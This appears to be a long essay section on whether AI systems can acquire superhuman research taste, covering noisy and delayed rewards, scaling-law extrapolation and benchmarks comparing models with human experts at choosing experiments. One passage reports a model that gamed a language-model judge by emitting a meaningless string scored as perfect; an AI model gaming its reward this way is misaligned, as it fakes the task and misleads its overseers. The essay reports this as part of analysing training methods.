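Some bits are also more useful than others. The bit that records whether a project succeeded is nearly always worth having, while the bits that record the exact wording of a hasty online comment almost never are. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman Go players even though its reward carries so little information. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in depth and does less for general ability. That might be acceptable for a policy that only has to choose AI experiments.

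The most important reply to the information argument is that a researcher learns from much more than the final outcome. Patel gives the example of someone who runs a business for ten years and learns a great deal, very little of it from finding out at the end whether the business succeeded. Karpathy adds that people review their work and decide which parts went well. He expects training methods to start doing this too, though he hadn't yet seen anyone show convincingly that it works at scale. The research world model in LM2LM already does something similar, since its predictions improved when it read the results of real experiments. The information argument therefore applies to what a policy can learn from the final score alone, but a training run also produces logs with thousands of other measurements.

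### Months of delay

Suppose small experiments take two months, pretraining takes three, and post-training and testing take another two. The reward for a choice made at the start then arrives seven months later. LM2LM updated its policy 96 times, and each update depended on the one before. At seven months each, 96 updates would take 56 years. Training several large models in parallel would give more scores for each update but would not shorten the wait.

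One finished model may not settle the matter either. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount a dispute over normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. The original 2017 transformer put them after each block (post-norm), which made training delicate. In 2018, researchers moved them before the block (pre-norm). An influential comparison in 2019 favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. The question took nearly three years to settle, and was resolved by a theoretical analysis in 2020. Pre-norm's advantage is largest in deep models, which are the most expensive to test.

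### How many runs it takes to see a difference

To tell two recipes apart, a developer can train several models with each and compare the averages. A common standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs needed for each recipe is then about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference divided by the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. If the true difference is half that standard deviation, d is 0.5 and n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63.

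In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how large this variation can be. They trained models on 25 recipes for pretraining data and ran each recipe at the largest size, one billion parameters, with three random seeds. On most tasks, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes. With that much noise, confirming a one-point improvement takes 63 runs of each of the two recipes being compared. At ten large-model runs a year, those 126 runs would take more than twelve years. Confirming a four-point improvement would take only four runs of each recipe.

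Training a policy doesn't require this much certainty about every comparison. With one run of each recipe and a d of 0.5, the better recipe still scores higher 64% of the time, so the reward pushes the policy in the right direction more often than not. Training on such a noisy reward can work with thousands of comparisons, as it can with unreliable human raters, but that many comparisons aren't feasible with large models.

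### Which of fifty choices deserves the credit

Suppose fifty independent choices go into one model and contribute equally to the variation in its score. If each contribution has a standard deviation of s, the total has a standard deviation of s√50. The correlation between one choice and the total is therefore

s / (s√50) = 1/√50 ≈ 0.14

Each choice explains 2% of the variation in the score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 390 finished models, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. Analysing all fifty choices together could reduce this to just over fifty models if there were no noise and the effects added up. But real training runs are noisy, and some changes help only when combined with others.

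The usual remedy is to remove one change at a time and see how much the score drops. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a reinforcement learning recipe with eight main components. Each test on an 8-billion-parameter model took 16,000 GPU-hours, and the whole study took more than 400,000. Testing fifty choices this way would take 800,000 GPU-hours, or 5 million if each test were as large as the study's largest run, which used 100,000. If the effects were small compared with the noise, the developer would also have to repeat every test dozens of times.

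This method assigns credit properly, but only for the effect a change has when all the others are present. Two changes that do the same job will each look useless, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Fifty choices form 1,225 pairs, which is too many to test on large models. Some results are also too similar to settle a choice. Khatri and colleagues found that three ways of normalising advantages performed similarly, so they picked one because it was marginally better and because it was theoretically sound, and the second reason is a human judgment.

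### Replacing large runs with small ones

By Lourie and colleagues' count, a single run at one billion parameters costs as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million, if the amount of training text grows with the model. A developer could therefore get thousands of rewards from small models and predict what would happen at full size. The standard tool is a scaling law such as

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

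where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from small models and then extrapolate.

Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning mostly explains the erratic results that have led many researchers to believe models this small are unsuitable for scaling laws. Tuning means choosing the settings for a training run, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no usable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

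Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If someone tries four random settings on the smaller model, there is therefore a 72% chance (0.92⁴) that none of them comes close. If each of a policy's proposals gets only a few runs, the reward will partly measure which proposals happened to suit the settings tried.

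Long extrapolations are unreliable even with better tuning. The laws predicted losses well across about one order of magnitude. Further out, the prediction depends mostly on the irreducible loss, and estimates of that varied widely between samples of runs. When Lourie and colleagues returned to the dispute over normalisation layers, the fitted laws predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those they tested if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared the same one. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they tested, and they conclude that small-scale work "requires judgment". A reward based on extrapolation would include somebody's judgment about which assumption to make.

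Extrapolation can also go wrong for reinforcement learning, where the score levels off. Khatri and colleagues describe the score after compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Here are two made-up methods that both start at 0.20 and have a B of 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 3,000.

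| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A policy rewarded after 1,000 GPU-hours would learn to propose the fast method, which is the worse choice for any run longer than about 4,500. Khatri and colleagues found real methods that looked better with little compute and worse with a lot. Fitting a curve to the scores over the course of a run helps to predict such reversals. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found extrapolation reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. However, both results are for extrapolation to at most twice the compute, and making a model a hundred times larger, with a hundred times more training text, takes 10,000 times the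 compute.

### Which small-scale gains last

Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. Some newer optimisers trained models below one billion parameters 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast. A reward based on small models would have overstated the value of a new optimiser for larger ones.

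A gain that shrinks as models grow doesn't always mean the idea was bad. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested starting a model's parameters closer to zero. This lowered the loss by about 0.05 at 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. The paper traced the decline to a small constant in the normalisation layers, which masked the difference, and to a tendency for attention to concentrate on the first token. Fixing both restored the gain. A policy rewarded on the large model's score would have learned to drop the idea, so recovering it took skill at interpreting a disappointing result.

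The evidence on training data is mixed. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two data recipes would be better at one billion. They were right about 80% of the time, and each small run took roughly 2% of the compute of a large one. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried made better use of compute than ranking the small models. That accuracy is good for a reward that takes so little compute, provided the errors don't consistently favour one kind of data.

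In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that one source of such errors is that researchers usually compare datasets with identical training settings, whereas developers tune the settings to the dataset they have chosen. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which of two versions of a dataset looked better. Training the small models with a tiny learning rate largely solved this problem. Across 23 data recipes, the rank correlation between the results of 125-million-parameter models and those of tuned one-billion-parameter models rose above 0.95.

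That result is for loss, not capability. Models with equal loss have similar capabilities if they are trained on the same data, but Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks this link. They also cite a finding that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improve predictably with scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone can't establish whether their results will hold at larger scales. A developer can therefore rely less on large models but still needs them to check the results.

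### Feedback before the model is finished

Better measurements can make small runs more informative. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) scores a benchmark by dividing the gap between the best and worst models by the typical variation between the last few checkpoints of a run. Benchmarks with higher ratios better predicted which data recipe would do best at a larger model size (correlation 0.79). Averaging scores over several checkpoints also improved predictions, although it can't remove luck that affects the whole run, such as the order of the training data.

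Another improvement is to replace accuracy with the probability a model gives to the correct answer. If that probability rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, accuracy doesn't change even though the model has improved. With measures like this, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better recipe more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two for coding, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute. This is probably the most useful of the remedies because it requires almost nothing extra. But it still scores the whole recipe, so it doesn't show which of fifty choices helped.

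A learned value estimate could. It predicts the final score from an unfinished project, and each step earns

reward for a step = estimate after the step − estimate before it

An experiment that raises the predicted final score from 60 to 62 immediately receives a reward of 2. An experiment that rules out a bad approach can also receive a reward, if the prediction reflects what the project gained from it. But the predictor has to be trained on completed projects, and ten large models a year would provide only a hundred examples in a decade. It could be trained on small projects instead, but its accuracy would then depend on whether the patterns it learned from them also hold for large ones.

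A language model could also judge each step directly. Karpathy told Patel about a model trained against a language-model judge that suddenly appeared to have solved every mathematics problem. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as perfect. The developers could teach the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expects other strings would take its place. He thinks such a judge may last for 10 or 20 steps of training, but not for 100 or 1,000. In notes on training models for subjective work, anruigu (2026) warns that models which score individual steps tend to reward things that don't improve the final result.

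LM2LM avoided this kind of failure over its 96 updates because new experiments kept correcting the world model. This would work here only if small experiments could reveal the judge's mistakes. Correcting mistakes that appear only at full size would require another large model each time.

### Whether benchmarks avoid human judgment

A benchmark score passes the weak test if a program marks the answers, but people still choose the benchmarks and decide how much each one counts. Suppose recipe A scores 80 on mathematics and 60 on coding, while recipe B scores 74 and 68. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 71 to 70. If mathematics counts double, A leads by about 73 to 72, and the policy would be rewarded for choosing A over B instead.

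These decisions take much less human time than rating thousands of proposals, but people have to keep making them. Magnusson and colleagues chose ten multiple-choice benchmarks suited to models of up to one billion parameters, and they note that larger models would need different ones.

Optimising a benchmark directly also makes it less informative. A score reflects both general capability and things that help only on that benchmark, such as training text that resembles its questions. If the two vary equally and independently between recipes, then on average half of a recipe's lead over the mean score comes from general capability, or about 3 points of a 6-point lead. Training a policy to raise the score will shrink that share if the benchmark-specific part is easier to raise.

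Ord suspects that reinforcement learning is already having a similar effect. When developers scaled up pretraining, higher benchmark scores came with new abilities that nobody had aimed for, but the recent gains have come in mathematics and software engineering, the areas developers chose to train on. Ord hasn't tested this hypothesis, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' experience that optimising a single alignment benchmark produced gains that didn't generalise.

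The strongest support for the second premise of the bottleneck argument is that the capability of finished models is too sparse, slow and noisy a reward to train a policy by itself. But the shortage is of finished models, and more compute or better ways of learning from small runs would ease it, while more human raters would not.

### Choices this reward could train

The choices best suited to this kind of training are changes to a model's architecture or optimiser with the training data held fixed. Loss is then a good guide to capability, and a developer can afford thousands of well-tuned small runs. The finished models would mainly be used to check which small-scale results carry over. The developer could learn more from each finished model by having the policy predict forty of its benchmark scores in advance. This would give the policy forty errors to learn from instead of one reward,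 although many of the errors would be related. The policy can also be trained on choices between very different data recipes, but the reward is less reliable.

Small improvements are much harder to reward, even though fifty of them together might matter more than one large one. The same is true of changes that work only in combination, or only in models too expensive to train more than a few times. The reward is weakest for work whose benefit appears several models later, such as finding out why a promising method keeps failing. If the benefit appears in the third model and each model takes seven months, the score comes after 21 months and also reflects about 150 other choices.

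## Taste that improves without being trained for

Even if superhuman taste must come from training on some reward, as the bottleneck argument says, that reward might not have to score research choices. The argument assumes that it must. Developers already use reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check an answer in seconds. If the judgment that models learn there carries over to research, it matters much less that research proposals are hard to score.

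Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems taking over AI development, suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a while and then get good at. Its three precedents are explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. These precedents are limited because ordinary text contains plenty of examples of all three skills. Models also only had to match people at them to impress, while a fast takeoff needs AI systems with better taste than the best researchers.

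### How checkable tasks could teach judgment

Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem. Each approach takes 1,000 tokens to carry out in full, and one in ten works. A model that finishes every approach it starts can try ten, so it solves the problem 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A model that recognises a failing approach after 200 tokens, and never gives up on a good one, can try 46 and succeeds 99% of the time. A reward based only on the final answer therefore strongly favours the model that can judge its own unfinished work. Researchers use much the same skill when they stop a failing experiment early.

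DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is evidence that something like this happens in practice. DeepSeek rewarded it using simple rules that mostly checked the final answer. Over thousands of training updates, its responses grew from a few hundred tokens to about ten thousand, and its scores on competition mathematics rose. The longer responses often went back over earlier steps or switched to another approach, although the rules did not directly reward either behavior.

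A model can also learn during a task by reading the results of what it has already tried, as in execution-guided search. In a long project, a model with mediocre first guesses might therefore be choosing good experiments by its tenth. Training on long tasks would reward making good use of results. Because that skill is general, the developer wouldn't have to teach the model what works in each area of research.

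It is doubtful that this improvement transfers to research. A model that suspects an error in a proof can check by trying an example within the same attempt, but it has no comparable check when it suspects that a research direction isn't worth six months.

### How people learn taste

Human researchers are a reason to think that taste can develop without a clean reward. They get little real feedback, much of it noisy, yet some develop excellent judgment. One explanation is that they learn to evaluate their own attempts. They notice when an argument feels forced or a result looks too good, act on that feeling, and adjust their instincts when an experiment or a colleague proves them wrong. Outside feedback then only has to correct their self-evaluation occasionally, rather than score every decision.

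However, an internal judge that gets too little correction can become badly inaccurate, as LM2LM's world model did when its records stayed fixed. The version that stayed accurate through the main training run needed about one new experiment for every 246 predictions. So it needed regular correction, but only a little, at least on a narrow set of problems where every correction was a measured result.

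The comparison also leaves out how much of the feedback people receive reflects other people's taste. A doctoral student learns what is worth doing partly from a supervisor who calls the student's latest idea dull. A language model's pretraining data contains many such opinions, but they are about other people's ideas rather than the model's own.

Another objection is that people choose what to try and then see the results. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a small carriage and saw much the same things. The passive kittens didn't put out their paws properly when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they didn't avoid visible drops. A language model in pretraining is similarly passive, since it doesn't influence what it reads next. In later training it does act, but usually towards a goal someone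 else set, so it might learn to carry out projects without learning to choose between them.

Kittens are a distant analogy for language models, but if the objection is right, general training should improve a model's coding much more than its choice of experiments. Testing this requires measuring the quality of those choices separately from the coding.

### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

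Jaffe and Sherburn built their benchmark to provide such a measure. They wrote eight tasks from scratch and have kept them private so that models can't train on the solutions. The tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each task has a continuous score, and the best achievable score is far above experts' scores.

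The model under test, the Researcher, can read the task, look at the data and search the web before it describes an experiment. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 and reports what happened. It isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. One monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next. The Researcher sees how each submission scores on a validation set, but the final score comes from a hidden test set.

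A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. Experiments run one at a time, and the Researcher's thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to the task and spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature beforehand. They used the same Coder and budgets as the models, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the baseline. The models' results are averages over six runs per task, so to beat the baseline, a model's average has to exceed the best expert attempt.

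The compute multiplier compares how long the expert and the model each took to reach the final score of the weaker run. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, while the model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, and the model gets no extra credit for reaching 1.5. If the model's run is weaker, the multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by the time the model took. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

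Comparing two runs directly is not very informative when they are far apart. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0) is closest in time, then convert the result into expert units. The multipliers of the newest models depend partly on that conversion.

Splitting the work between two agents could hide some of a model's taste, since the Researcher never sees the code. But when Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 as the Researcher alone, so the split doesn't appear to have hurt its performance.

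### How the models did

The table shows some of the 20 models, in order of compute multiplier. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score after the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
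| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 has a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1, so the others may not be better than the experts. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, on which multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but comparing every model on the other seven barely changes its result (2.25). A run with Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, including the GPU, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

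Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. A statistical test places the change at the release of GPT-5.2. The final scores, by contrast, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, although the interval is wide (8.4 to 29.8).

The two measures can diverge this much because progress within a run slows down. Suppose that towards the end of a run each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score, for the expert and the model alike. A model with a compute multiplier of m then finishes with a score of

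1 + 0.1 × log₂ m

which is 1.1 when m is 2 and 1.2 when m is 4. Rapid growth in compute efficiency therefore produces only modest growth in the final score. Between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by 78% and the final score by 3%. The compute multiplier is the right figure for estimating how much hardware better taste could replace. But a laboratory that gave Opus 5.5 the experts' budget should expect slightly better results than theirs, not results twice as good.

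The slowdown may also account for some of the acceleration. If each doubling of compute adds only 0.05 to the score instead of 0.1, an improvement of 0.1 counts as a fourfold gain in efficiency instead of a twofold one. As models approach the level that experts reach late in a run, equal improvements in score could count as larger and larger gains in efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the doubling time gets longer when they cut the runs short, which fits this explanation, but the change was within the margin of error from ten hours upwards.

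### What the experts still do better

The experts worked in smaller steps, usually changing one thing at a time. In their best attempts they proposed an average of 49 experiments per run, about twice as many as Opus 5.5. They cancelled 11% of their experiments, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and under 1% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 often packed several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through unless it found a bug. The models' efficiency therefore seems to come mostly from picking better experiments, and they could gain more by learning when to stop one early.

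Models were also worse than humans at deciding whether a result was significant. The humans who did best first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

That weakness matters little on this benchmark, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed tasks with fast, low-noise scoring. It would matter more on noisier tasks. If a researcher tries 24 equally good variants once each and the noise follows a bell curve, the best one will look nearly two standard deviations better than it is. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the high end of what Magnusson and colleagues measured for pretraining recipes, the researcher would see an improvement of almost 4 points where there was none.

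Neither side invented much. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed submissions combine published components in a way that nobody has published.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- Invented submissions contain at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

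Most submissions were tuned in runs with multipliers below 0.5 and composed in runs above that. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 540 submissions counted as invented. A search of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient tenth of runs also found no inventions.

The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented nothing either. The result may reflect the tasks more than the models, since 40 hours on one chip leaves little time to develop a new method, and combining known ones works well. Still, Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress so far has come from shallow or moderately deep optimisation, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

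### Taste or the optimisation of a metric

It is debatable whether any of this should count as research taste. Every task supplies a goal, a fast score and validation data that closely resemble the final test. A system that makes sensible changes and keeps whatever raises the score is optimising a metric, and models are already known to be very good at that. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3 times in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026, but few people would conclude that the models' research judgment improved seventeenfold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

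However, optimising a metric with about two dozen experiments requires judgment about which ones to run. Older models such as o1 often only adjusted the settings of their first valid submission, the simplest form of metric optimisation, and they scored very badly. Every model used the same Coder, so better programming can't explain the difference between o1 and Opus 5.5. If taste includes deciding which experiment to run next on a given problem, the benchmark measures part of it. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste in language models, calls this part "tactical taste" and describes it as choosing how to climb the mountain.

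The more substantial disagreement is about whether the skill depends on having a clean metric, since researchers often have to decide what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by withholding the metric on four tasks. The models no longer saw the validation data, the scores or the scoring code, and knew only that a hidden score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with the metric | Multiplier without it | Share retained |
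|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Withholding the metric roughly halved the multipliers, but neither drop is statistically significant with four tasks. The experts had the metric, so the multipliers without it understate how the models would compare with experts who also lacked it. Opus 5.0 was about 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the metric and about 9 times as efficient without it. If the newer model had only become better at following a visible score, its lead should have shrunk when the metric was withheld.

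In almost every run, the models built their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on it often predicted the test poorly. The newer model was therefore better at choosing what to measure, although it was still trying to guess a metric someone else had chosen.

### Choosing the next step in real research

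Anthropic has also tested its models on real research sessions, most of which have no single score to optimise. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether that suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

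Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, Opus 4.6 55%, Opus 4.7 59% and Mythos Preview 64%. Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the steady rise.

These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because all 129 moments were ones where the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction w of a researcher's decisions resemble the bad ones and the rest resemble the strong ones. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, it would win half the time overall when

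0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.5

which gives w = 0.68. It would therefore come out ahead only against somebody who took a detour at more than two decisions in three. The judge could favour suggestions that read like its own, too. The trend is better evidence than the level, and it points the same way as the benchmark.

### What the improvement is a by-product of

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that their trend may reflect general gains in capability, because the leading laboratories may not yet be training directly for experimental taste. If so, direct training could make taste improve even faster.

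Some evidence that taste can improve as a by-product comes from giving the same model more time to think. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Its parameters didn't change, so more than half of its measured taste at maximum effort depended on reasoning for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep working during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It read more widely, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. They estimate that this made it 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version at maximum effort, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

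Experimental taste has recently improved faster than general ability, which suggests that it isn't simply a by-product. The compute multiplier used to double with every 15.7-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. The flattening of scores within runs could explain some of this. Laboratories may also have started training models on long machine learning tasks with measurable results, which would improve experimental taste whether or not anyone intended it.

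Premise 1 would still hold in that case, because the models would have learned taste from a reward for research. But premise 3 would fail, because the reward would be a measured result, not a human opinion. Laboratories could also be paying researchers to rate experiments and training on the ratings, which would fit both premises. The benchmark can't show which is happening because it tests finished models, not how developers trained them. Still, if human ratings did produce Opus 5.5's taste, they have probably taken it beyond the best of two or three experts on most of the problems those experts were hired to solve, which would count against the claim that such training stops at human level.

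Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that research taste will improve only up to a point without being trained for. It says that more compute and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that getting past that point might require a new idea on the scale of the transformer. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving so far. It also reports that Claude's judgment still falls well short of people's in choosing goals, and a benchmark that supplies the goal doesn't test that ability.

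## Choosing which problems to work on

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "people still set our research priorities", even as agents take over more of the work that follows. According to Fortune (2026), the company ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's statement describes how it currently divides the work, but doesn't show that models would choose worse, since a company could also keep people in that role for safety reasons.

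Choosing a problem is harder to reward than choosing an experiment because results on different problems can rarely be scored on the same scale. Two experiments that aim to lower the same model's loss can be compared by their results. But if one project lowers the loss by 2% and another finds out why a model deceives its users, somebody has to decide how much each result is worth. Jaffe and Sherburn's test without the metric avoided this difficulty because it still had a hidden score.

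### Problems that serve a known goal

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. When the experts don't all fit in fast memory, the computer loses time fetching them. One research question is how to reduce these transfers. If the goal is to run a given model faster on a given machine, this question is worth only as much as the speedup it leads to. A developer could have agents spend the same budget on this question and on another, such as how to store the model's parameters in less memory, and reward whichever choice produced the larger speedup.

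This reward would be noisier than an execution reward, because a failed project doesn't show whether the problem or the work was at fault. Suppose one in five attempts succeeds on a promising problem and one in twenty on an unpromising one, and a given problem is equally likely to be either. One failed attempt lowers the probability that the problem is promising only from 50% to 46%, and ten failures in a row still leave it at 15%.

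Scoring a choice of problem also requires carrying out a whole project. Anthropic's nine-agent study of weak supervision cost about $18,000. At that price, a training run that scored 25,600 choices, with one project for each, would cost about $461 million.

*TastyBench* estimates what research leads to with a proxy that is easier to compute, citation velocity, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's citations over time. *TastyBench* defends it as a decent measure of how much a paper accelerated its field, because it gives high scores to efficiency improvements that many researchers can quickly reuse. But it has the same drawbacks as any other reward based on early citations.

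### Problems where the goal is in doubt

Another research question is how a language model's personas (the characters it can take on) are organised, and whether training can control them. Researchers can measure parts of this, for example by training a model to show one trait and checking whether its behaviour changes elsewhere. But the value of the answer depends on which failures a researcher expects. Someone who fears that a harmful character will emerge during training would value it much more than someone who fears that a model will keep up a pleasant persona while pursuing other aims.

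Experiments could help settle which of these failures is more likely, but not how much risk is acceptable or whether a small chance of catastrophe matters more than frequent minor harm. Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers disagree about both kinds of question.

This division differs from the one between safety and capability research. Weak supervision is a safety problem with a clear score, while whether to build a better programmer or a better tutor is a capability question that depends on a company's goals. Most real choices involve both scores and goals. Even the question about fetching experts matters little to someone whose machines have plenty of fast memory.

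The third premise of the bottleneck argument is that the reward must draw on human judgment. For the choice of goals, this is close to true by definition, because somebody has to say why a measurement matters. It is also unclear what superhuman taste in goals would mean. It could mean reaching the conclusions that people would reach if they knew more and thought for longer, but nobody can observe those conclusions and use them as a reward.

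### Comparing models' ideas with later papers

Researchers have no score for how good a problem is, so they have compared models' choices with people's. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. Each agent had 20 steps to search the literature and write one proposal. The researchers then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that appeared between January and August 2026. The number of papers per area ranged from 1,136 on automated research to 5,188 on machine learning systems.

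A language model summarised every idea in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A judge model compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which parts matched. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of the human papers match another human paper on some part, the weight of that part is

−log₂ p

Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28% matched another on the problem and 4% on the approach, which gives weights of 1.8 for a problem match and 4.6 for an approach match.

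Human papers scored 11% to 14% when compared with one another, and Zhong and colleagues treat this as the human level. On average, the six models reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% on a similar measure of the literature they cited. The human papers had an advantage because a paper from August 2026 could respond to events earlier that year. Sample size explains less of the gap. Most groups contained 300 proposals, but two models still fell well short when they wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

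Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a community works on but not the approaches it takes. The models matched far more problems than approaches, but so did the human papers. The table therefore divides each model's matches by the human papers' matches on the same part and averages the results over the four areas and four ways of instructing the agents.

| Share of the human level | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
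|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, 2025) | 26% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 9% | 8% | 5% | 1% |

By this measure, Llama 4 Scout matched problems no better than it matched approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did somewhat better on problems than on approaches but still missed most of the problems. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that models choose problems as people do and struggle only with the details.

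The agents' choices were also narrow when nobody assigned a topic. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 different tasks, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers. Assigning topics according to how often they occur in the literature raised the count to 125. Letting later agents read earlier proposals as well raised it to 192. Much of the variety therefore came from topics that people had already chosen. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* also found that models' ideas cluster around particular patterns, while human papers spread more widely.

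### Whether a match is the right standard

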